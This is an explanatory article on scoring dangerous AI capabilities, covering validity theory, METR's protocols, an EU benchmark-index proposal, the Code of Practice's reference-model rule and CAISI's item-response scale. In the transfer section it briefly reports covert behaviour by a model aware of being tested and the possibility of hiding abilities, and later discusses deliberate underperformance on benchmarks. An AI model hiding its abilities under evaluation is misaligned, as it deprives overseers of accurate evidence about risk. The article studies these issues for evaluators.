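# Scoring dangerous AI capabilities, and whether the scores hold in other settings

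## What a dangerous-capability score is and what makes it valid

A dangerous-capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI system performs on tests of abilities that could enable severe harm, such as developing exploits for software flaws or guiding work on a pathogen. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and what protections it needs first.

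*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer by Carter Musheno published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. By that definition, the danger depends on who uses the model. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone but can't supply centrifuges, so a state that already has them may gain something that a hobbyist doesn't. A test score is therefore only one piece of evidence about risk, and often a fairly indirect one.

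### From tasks to a threshold

A dangerous-capability score comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. For example, a benchmark might consist of 100 practice computers, each containing a secret string of text that a model has to break in and retrieve. A program checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one, and the score is the share of correct answers. If a task has no single right answer, such as planning a laboratory procedure, a human expert or a second AI model has to grade it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81% used exact matching for at least part of their grading, 17% used AI graders and 13% used human ratings.

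An index condenses several benchmarks or ratings into one number. The simplest method is to average them, but this isn't neutral, because a topic with three benchmarks counts three times. A fitted statistical model can have the same weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two would in effect double its weight in the paper's own scale, even if the questions stayed the same. Other methods derive the weights from the results. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, while item response theory, a method from human testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty together. An ability estimated in this way is called a latent capability because it is inferred from the pattern of results across tasks, not observed directly.

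A threshold is the level of capability at which a law or company policy requires some action. Companies tend to describe theirs in words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No benchmark measures this ability directly, so someone has to decide which test result will count as reaching the threshold. The Forum considers this among the most challenging parts of the work. Developers often use human experts as the yardstick. If a novice with the model still does far worse than a trained virologist on the key technical tasks, they infer that a barrier remains. They can also avoid the decision by comparing a new model with an older one that they already consider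 safe. This takes little effort and is reasonable when the new model scores consistently lower, but it doesn't help much when the new model beats all its predecessors.

The practice is only a few years old. In 2023 the group now called METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, published results on a dozen tasks. In March 2024 Google DeepMind researchers published a set of tests covering persuasion, cybersecurity and a model's ability to spread and to reason about itself. METR's 2024 protocol showed how to combine results from such tests into one score. It sorts tasks by how long they take a person, so that level k holds tasks of 4ᵏ to 4ᵏ⁺¹ minutes, from a few minutes at level 0 to a month's work at level 6. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the seven averages to get L, and calculates a "horizon" of H = 4ᴸ / 60 hours. A model with success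 rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the five easiest levels, and zero above them, gets L = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. A model with a more unusual pattern, completing only 70% of the ten-minute tasks but 20% of the month-long ones, gets 2.8 hours. METR advised evaluators to assume that the total is misleading in such cases. As a deliberately cautious starting point, METR thought a horizon under one hour made a catastrophic risk above 0.1% unlikely, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold.

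METR also published guidelines on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance a model is capable of. If evaluators put in too little effort, a capable model can look safe. METR recommended that they sort the model's failures by type. Some failures are spurious, such as when the software cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success, because an outsider could easily fix them too. A model that misunderstands a technical concept has probably reached a real limit, so evaluators try to fix the problem on separate practice tasks and then count any failures that remain. Other failures involve trade-offs, such as when a model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of budget, and evaluators can treat these either way. They then add a safety margin for what others might achieve later.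 METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

### What a score depends on besides the model

A dangerous-capability score may change if almost any part of the test procedure changes. What evaluators call the test configuration includes the model version, the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model access to those tools, provides memory and runs the model in a loop. It also includes the token budget (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write) and the safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and other measures against harmful use. The score also depends on the choice of tasks, the grader and, where people work alongside the model, the user. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, so their results depend partly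 on who takes part.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards made it refuse. Some developers therefore keep versions with reduced refusals for testing because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, even attackers with few resources can get around refusal training. A model that fails an assessment with today's tools may also pass it with next year's, so the Forum suggests leaving a buffer or giving results a limited period of validity.

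Whether a tight token budget counts as a flaw depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes this distinction. If the score is meant to describe the model's ability, a limit that stops the model halfway through a task makes the measurement invalid. If the score is meant to describe one specific combination of model, scaffold and budget, the measurement is valid, and the problem arises when someone applies it to a different combination. Much of the disagreement about scores plausibly arises because people have different ideas of what the scores measure.

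### Kane's chain of inferences

Educational testing has dealt with this kind of problem for decades. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score and do with it, so a test can be valid for one purpose but not another. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) describes, for medical teachers, the four inferences that lead from a performance to a decision.

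Scoring turns what the test-taker did into a recorded mark. If a model finds the secret string in a file that the test's builders left accessible, the grader records a break-in that never took place. Generalisation extends the result from the sampled tasks to all tasks of that kind. A benchmark in which nearly every practice computer hosts a website provides evidence about attacks on websites but little about attacks on phones. Extrapolation extends the conclusion to settings outside the test. The practice computers have no defenders, whereas a bank employs people who may notice an intruder. The decision inference is that the performance is a sound basis for acting. Cook and Hatala illustrate it with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless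 biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't improve outcomes.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply the scheme to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A (M ∧ A → I), and more ambitious inferences need more assumptions. Their main case is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set following the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet therefore gave good support for inferences about which methods were improving, but not for treating its error rates as those of image recognition in general.

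Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the same split in a scale of general AI capability built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu tested the scale against all four of Kane's inferences. Scoring failed, since six of the nine linking benchmarks that could be tested behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. Generalisation was not established. Extrapolation passed, though Zhu adds that almost any competent measure would have passed it. The decision step also passed, but with an unexpected pattern of errors. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of 496 models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the distances between models changed enough to roughly halve the estimated link between capability and price under two of three statistical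 treatments, and to cut it by a quarter under the third.

A threshold depends on a model's absolute score. Two models can keep the same order on every version of a test while both their scores move from one side of 50% to the other. So evidence that a benchmark ranks models well, which is the most common kind of evidence, doesn't show that a fixed score on it is a meaningful threshold.

The steps are also hard to combine because the evidence for each usually comes from a different study. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two steps can each be well supported while the chain they form is not. One study may show that a base model answers legal questions well, and another that a law firm's reviewed memos contain few errors. If the firm uses a different product on different cases, the two findings can't be combined into one argument, even though both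 are about "legal reasoning". Combining them requires the object, population, conditions, outcome and period all to match, or separate evidence to account for any difference.

### Construct validity, predictive validity and measurement invariance

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. A score is less valid when it also reflects something else. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the benchmarks in their review required a particular output format, which a model can get wrong even when it has the ability being tested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it doesn't directly show how valid dangerous-capability tests are, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges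 that developers' benchmarks have the same problem.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a form of criterion validity, which is agreement with an accepted external standard. Such a standard is hard to find for dangerous capabilities because the outcomes of most concern are rare or have never happened, and nobody can ethically stage them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its analysis because there is no gold standard. Evaluators can still check a score against an outcome that is easier to observe, such as whether a written biology test predicts how well people do laboratory work with the model's help.

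Measurement invariance means that equally able test-takers from different groups have the same chance of succeeding on each task. Without it, a difference in scores between groups may reflect the test rather than ability. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, raises this problem for comparisons between people and models, and it applies directly to any threshold of the form "performs at expert level". Invariance can also fail between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found 13 items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models differed even when their overall refusal scores matched. When the researchers scored standard, contextual and copyright requests separately, only one such item remained. Some of that improvement may be an artefact, since the new scores are based on the same items and can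 absorb differences between developers. Even so, the result suggests that a single score may mix several abilities. HarmBench measures refusal, but the same statistical problem applies to capability scores.

### Three kinds of transfer

Transferring a score means using a result from one configuration, setting or population to draw a conclusion about another. This is hard to avoid, because people test models to learn how they behave outside the test.

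When a score is applied to another test setting, the tasks or their surroundings change. For example, the questions may be open-ended instead of multiple-choice, or the practice network may be defended instead of undefended. Applying the score is more complicated if the model can tell when it's being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour. The experiment measured behaviour rather than ability, but a model that recognises a test could in principle hide an ability too.

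When a score is transferred to another tool configuration, the tasks stay the same but the scaffold, tools, budget or safeguards change. In a transfer to another population, the test-takers or users change. For example, students in a trial may gain more or less from a model than experts would, and a scale fitted to one developer's models may not suit another's.

Cook and Hatala write that, strictly, evidence of validity applies only to the purpose, context and group for which it was collected. They also acknowledge that testers routinely borrow evidence from elsewhere and that forbidding this would be impractical. They ask testers to give reasons why the differences don't matter for the conclusion, and they require stronger proof where a mistake would be more serious.

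### An invented example

In an invented example, a company's policy requires extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of a 100-task cyber benchmark. The model solves 30% with basic tools and a small token budget. When a different team gives it better tools and a larger token budget, it solves 55%.

The 30% score supports only the conclusion that the model falls short of the threshold with those tools and that budget. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. But the company can't conclude that the model would also fall short with better tools or a larger budget. The tools limited the score, so releasing the model because of the 30% would have been a mistake.

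The 55% shows what the model can reach with a better set-up, and a third team might get more out of it. But the model may not have crossed the threshold, because the same formula gives an interval of about 45% to 65%, which includes the threshold. Under METR's protocol, a company that wants to claim its model is below the threshold must either repeat the tasks until the whole interval lies below it or treat the model as above it. With a central estimate of 55%, treating the model as above the threshold seems sensible.

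How to interpret the 55% result also depends on how the company chose its 50% threshold. If it estimated what a determined attacker with good tools would need, then 55% is the relevant result. If it based the threshold on older models with basic tools, the two figures come from different configurations, and the company would have to work out what the threshold should be with the better tools before comparing them.

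The model was the same in both tests, so the 25-point gap comes from the tools and the budget. Because the second team changed both at once, finding out which mattered more would take two further runs, one with the better tools and the small budget and one with the basic tools and the large budget. The second team's higher score also doesn't justify ranking this model above a rival that scores 45% with the basic tools and the small budget. In that setup, the only one in which both models were tested, this model scored 30%.

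Neither figure measures how far a novice would get with the model's help (transfer to another population) or whether the attacks would succeed against a network that people are monitoring (transfer to another setting). If the testers used a version of the model that refuses less often, even the 30% may overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the released model, at least until someone bypasses its safeguards.

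## The European Union: a benchmark index for classifying models, and a rule for reusing results

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on the developers of models "with systemic risk". These developers must assess and reduce the risk that their models contribute to large-scale harm. A model can fall into this group by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because the definition is relative, a model could leave the group without changing if newer models overtake it.

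In practice, the main test is computing power. Article 51 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. Computing power is fairly easy to measure but only a rough guide to ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computing power and that benchmarks should supplement the threshold.

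*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into an index and compares each model's result with that of a reference model. It is an expert study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service.

### What the Commission has adopted

The study is a proposal, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) published it with a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Its editors attribute the recommendations to the authors alone. The authors leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk. The JRC (2025) said it expected this study and its companion reports to inform policy work under the Act.

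The Commission doesn't appear to have since adopted the index or any other set of benchmarks for this purpose. It could do so through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the AI Act allows it to make. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that made reviewing the computing threshold a priority for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

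Benchmarks can still affect how a model is classified without a delegated act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a company contest the presumption by using evidence of its model's capabilities to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company might well include a result from an index like this one in that evidence.

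### From benchmark scores to an index

Hobbhahn and colleagues first set out criteria for choosing benchmarks. Researchers and companies should already accept the benchmark (more than 100 citations is one suggested sign), and it should measure general abilities or add skills that the rest of the set leaves out. The questions have to be public if companies are to test their own models. They would rule out a benchmark, or use only part of it, if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. They would also drop saturated benchmarks, where the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

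They suggest six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified has tasks in which a model works as an agent on real software. The authors would use 50 of its 500 tasks.
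- MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering, and the authors would use a reduced version of it.

The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks, so it doesn't test how well models work as agents. These were run on 33 models, and a few missing results were filled in statistically.

The next step is to put the benchmarks on a common scale. If xᵢ is a model's score on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average score of the 33 models and sᵢ is the standard deviation of their scores, the standardised score is zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ. A model with a zᵢ of 1 is one standard deviation above average on that benchmark. Without this step, the benchmarks with the most widely spread scores would dominate the result.

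Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the weights wᵢ, with squares that add up to 1, that make the sum Σ wᵢzᵢ vary most between models. This sum is the first principal component. Further components capture the remaining variation, and each is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the first component is close to an average of all the benchmark scores, and the authors interpret it as general capability. In their example the weights are nearly equal, at 26%, 25%, 25% and 23% of the total.

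Since the averages, standard deviations and weights stay fixed once the analysis is complete, the calculation for a new model reduces to one line, with benchmark scores as fractions between 0 and 1:

Index = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25

Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA-diamond, M its score on MATH-level-5 and H its score on HumanEval.

An average model in the sample scores zero, and a perfect one would score 4.90. The coefficients differ more than the weights because each weight is divided by its benchmark's standard deviation. The models' scores vary less on GPQA-diamond than on HumanEval, so a percentage point on GPQA-diamond counts for about 1.65 times as much as one on HumanEval.

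For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the formula gives:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.977

The study's own table gives 0.993, because the coefficients are rounded only for display. The difference is tiny, but it matters because GPT-4o is also the example's reference model, and its score of 0.99 is the threshold. A company that entered GPT-4o's results into the printed formula would conclude that GPT-4o falls just below the threshold.

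| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.827 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
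| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold set by GPT-4o, but only two would reach one set by o1-preview. The authors call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and leave the real one to the regulator, adding that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. The regulator's choice of reference model therefore matters much more than the exact weights. The authors also recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Each change of benchmarks would produce a new formula, so an index of 1.5 would mean something different from one edition to the next.

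The first component explains 69% of the variance in the standardised scores, the second 18% and the third 6%. The index therefore leaves out almost a third of the variation between models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly the same index (1.83 and 1.78), but DeepSeek-V3 scores about ten points higher on MATH-level-5 and Claude scores five or six points higher on HumanEval. This may not matter much if the aim is to identify generally advanced models.

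It does matter for judging a specific danger. The authors say that coding benchmarks wouldn't be effective for assessing biological capabilities, and none of the four benchmarks measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The index is better understood as a way to decide which models need closer examination. In a companion JRC report, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend this kind of screening, with costly safety evaluations only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. A model that wrongly falls below the threshold could then miss the safety evaluations as well.

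### Stable rankings and unstable classifications

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the index by adding random noise to the scores, removing benchmarks and removing models. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. Identical rankings have a tau of 1.

With noise of 0.025 (2.5 percentage points) on each score, tau was 0.966, which means about nine of the 528 pairs among the 33 models swapped order. Noise of 0.05 lowered tau to 0.913, and noise of 0.1 lowered it to 0.82. (The report also prints 0.72 next to the 0.82, apparently by mistake.) Removing one benchmark left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two left it between 0.80 and 0.88. Removing 30 randomly chosen models and keeping three still gave an average tau of 0.81. The report calls the method "clearly sufficiently robust for all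 practical intents and purposes", but also describes the analysis as preliminary.

These results support the ranking but not the classification.

Tau counts every pair of models, including pairs like o3-mini and Llama-2-13B that are so far apart that no reasonable amount of noise would swap them, but deciding which models cross a threshold depends only on the models close to it.

If the noise on the four benchmarks is independent, its effect on the index is √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) × 0.025, or about 0.13. GPT-4o (0.993) and Mistral Large (0.942) differ by only 0.05. If the regulator set the threshold at 0.993 and testers ran the models again with this much noise, GPT-4o would fall below the threshold half the time and Qwen2.5-72B about one time in five, while Mistral Large would score above it about one time in three.

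The authors consider noise of 0.025 large, and they may be right about simple reruns, especially since they would average three runs on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro. But the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large is small, equivalent to about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or three of that benchmark's 198 questions.

The choice of benchmarks can also reverse the decision. Mistral Large beats GPT-4o only on MATH-level-5. If the regulator dropped any one of the other three benchmarks and kept the remaining coefficients, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o. In the paper, the coefficients are recalculated after each removal, which might put GPT-4o back ahead in the closest of these cases. Even with a tau above 0.9, dropping a benchmark could change the classification of a model near the threshold.

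A regulator could reduce the problem by placing the threshold in a wide gap between models. In the study's full table of 33 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 1.78 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, has 1.34. With a threshold halfway between them, noise of 0.025 would misplace either model less than 5% of the time. The study similarly suggests that the threshold should separate the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the best of the rest. This works only while there is a gap, and a new model could fill it at any time. The regulator could also treat models just below the threshold as if they had reached it, or require more tests for them.

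### How DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom

A test that fails to record what a model can do is a much bigger problem than noise. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers. In the example it ranked 31st of 33, behind Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek developed R1, ranked fifth.

Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. The grader had no answer to mark as correct, so the score mostly reflected the token limit. In Kane's terms, the scoring inference failed, and no choice of weights could correct it.

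The authors disclose this fault, describe their data as a proof of concept and warn that there may be other such cases. There probably are, since QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other three benchmarks. Llama-2-7B's score on MATH-level-5 is also implausibly high at 73.3%, slightly above o1-preview's, and may be one of the results the authors filled in statistically.

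The proposed screening procedure would have made the R1 error harder to notice. To save money, the authors suggest testing models in steps:

1. The company runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% doesn't count as having high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The company runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. The company runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the index.

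The percentages are illustrative. On the study's data, the screen mostly works. It removes 19 of the 33 models at the first step, and all nine models at or above GPT-4o's index reach the third. But R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have been removed at the first step and never tested on GPQA-diamond, where it scored 7.1%. That is below the 10% or so expected from guessing on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions, and a much clearer sign than the MMLU-Pro score that something had gone wrong.

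 GPQA-diamond's own questions have only four options, so guessing there would have given about 25%.

The authors specify the style of prompt, the randomness setting and the number of runs for these benchmarks, but not a token limit. To correct for companies that understate their models' abilities, they propose that the regulator's results take precedence if the regulator gets much better results with the methods the company says it used. This rule wouldn't necessarily have corrected R1's results, because the same methods could include the same token limit. Counting the unfinished answers would have revealed the problem.

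The R1 case also matters for relative capability assessment in general, which compares models with each other instead of measuring what each can do at its best. The paper argues that the agent benchmarks don't need the best possible scaffold, because only the differences between models matter. It suggests basic tools for running commands, writing Python and editing files. This is reasonable if basic tools hold all models back by about the same amount. The argument fails when a limit hardly affects GPT-4o but makes R1 lose most of its answers.

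Companies may also have a reason to score badly. A high score normally helps to sell a model, but on this index it could bring legal duties. The authors expect the risk to a company's reputation to deter deliberate underperformance, and they would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower a score. They acknowledge that a company could more easily hold a model back on the agent benchmarks, where the set-up leaves more room for choice.

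### Reusing an earlier model's assessment

A different relative comparison already has practical effects. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety and security chapter drafted by independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Signatories commit to assessing four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

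A company that has assessed a large model may want to release a smaller, cheaper version. The Code lets it do less for the new model if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company must compare the two separately for each risk, so the new model might qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

The older model can serve as the reference for a risk only if it meets three conditions in the Code:

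- The company has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the company has everything that it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
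- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The alternative in the first condition is surprisingly generous, because it lets a model from before July 2025 be a reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code. In that case, the company relies on the older model having been on the market without giving reasonable grounds for concern, rather than really reusing an assessment.

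Three conditions then apply to the new model. First, the company must not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant light benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the company must know of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk, and have no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased. The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify its conclusion in its report to the AI Office.

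In return, the company doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of the new model for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to update its report every six months. Nor does it have to publish a summary of the report for a similarly safe or safer model.

The Code doesn't expressly excuse the company from its own evaluations, though it lets any company avoid repeating earlier work that is still appropriate. It therefore most clearly reduces outside scrutiny, which makes the company's own benchmark comparison more important, because fewer outsiders will be able to find a mistake in it. Some of the AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, concerned independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's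 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Under another relative exemption in the Code, a company doesn't have to follow the security rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little. But the exemption gives no benchmarks or other method for establishing that a model is less capable.

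### Where the benchmark comparison could fail

The comparison could fail if the company doesn't bring out the new model's full ability. In the JRC study, R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all four benchmarks, so it would have looked less capable if it had been the new model and DeepSeek-V3 the reference. The exemption becomes easier to get when a fault lowers the new model's score, and harder when it lowers the reference's.

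To protect against this, the Code requires companies to run the benchmarks under its general rules for evaluations, which call for state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must at least match the efforts of people likely to misuse the model and the tools customers will probably use with it. They also need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. A company that followed these rules would probably have caught the R1 fault. But careful elicitation takes time and money, which a light benchmark is meant to save.

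Chance is another difficulty. If a company compares two equally capable models on four unrelated benchmarks, the new model has only about a one-in-sixteen chance of scoring no higher than the old one on all four. A strict reading would therefore deny the exemption to most models that deserve it. A lenient reading could wrongly exempt others, because on a single benchmark of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 55% will score no higher than one with a true rate of 50% about a quarter of the time. The Code doesn't put a number on a "negligible" margin or a "minor" increase, so much depends on how companies and the AI Office interpret these words. Because the Code requires a safety margin, the natural reading is that a company should count uncertainty against the exemption.

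The benchmarks may also miss the relevant ability. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI grader to map 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks onto the capabilities and tendencies that EU regulators care about. They describe a "benchmark-regulation gap", because these benchmarks weren't designed to measure systemic risks. Two models with equal scores on general knowledge could differ in how well they find software flaws. Equal scores also don't show that two models are equally capable when a benchmark is saturated, meaning both models get nearly everything right.

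The Code's other conditions cover some of these gaps. If a company releases the new model's parameters publicly when the reference model was available only through a controlled service, users can remove the new model's safeguards more easily. The benchmark scores wouldn't change, but the company would have to take the difference into account. However, the condition that requires this applies only to known differences and reasonably foreseeable effects, so it doesn't cover an ability that nobody has looked for.

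Small increases could also accumulate. If a company compares each new model with the one before and ignores a small increase each time, the fifth model might be much more capable than the first. The Code leaves it somewhat unclear whether a model that benefited from the exemption can later serve as a reference, since a reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. Comparing every new model with the original reference would avoid the problem.

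Finally, the reference model may turn out to be less safe than the company thought, because people find new ways to use it or better tools reveal abilities that the original tests missed. If it loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time unless the company finds that its risks are no longer acceptable.

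## The US government's statistical scale for comparing models

The EU study's index needs a result from every model on every benchmark, so a few missing results were filled in statistically. Missing results are a bigger problem for the US government, because it compares new models with ones it tested a year or more ago, often on benchmarks it has since replaced. It uses item response theory, which can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

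The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its work includes evaluating American and foreign AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The title of that page is the centre's new name, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described as recent in late October 2026. The centre published its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 under the old name, CAISI.

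CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, listed eight benchmark results side by side, with no overall scale. Kimi beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three benchmarks, all in science and mathematics, and lost on the other five, including both cyber benchmarks. Readers had to decide which model was more capable overall. By May 2026, only four of the eight benchmarks remained in CAISI's main table, so simple averages couldn't show how far newer models had moved beyond Kimi.

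### Item response theory

CAISI uses the simplest version of the method, the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model. It gives each AI model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a one-unit rise in capability multiplies the odds on every task by about 2.7.

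A program estimates the capabilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI then scales the results so that a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess Elo ratings. One unit of θ is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Adding 500 points to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the difference between θ and δ. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a score of 800 from one fit may not represent the same level as 800 from another.

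The method can compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A solves 50% of an old benchmark and 20% of a new one, while model B takes only the new one and solves 50%. Suppose also that the tasks within each benchmark are equally hard. A's odds of solving a task fall from 1 on the old benchmark to 0.25 on the new one, so the new tasks are four times as hard in terms of odds. B should then have odds of 4 on the old benchmark, which means solving 80% of it. This estimate depends on A's results because only A took both tests.

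In May 2026 CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800. The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14, which is a success rate of about 93%. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and about 99% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, a gain of only nine points.

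Both scores have a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between them has a margin of about 40 points, and the ratio of the odds lies between roughly 11 and 18.

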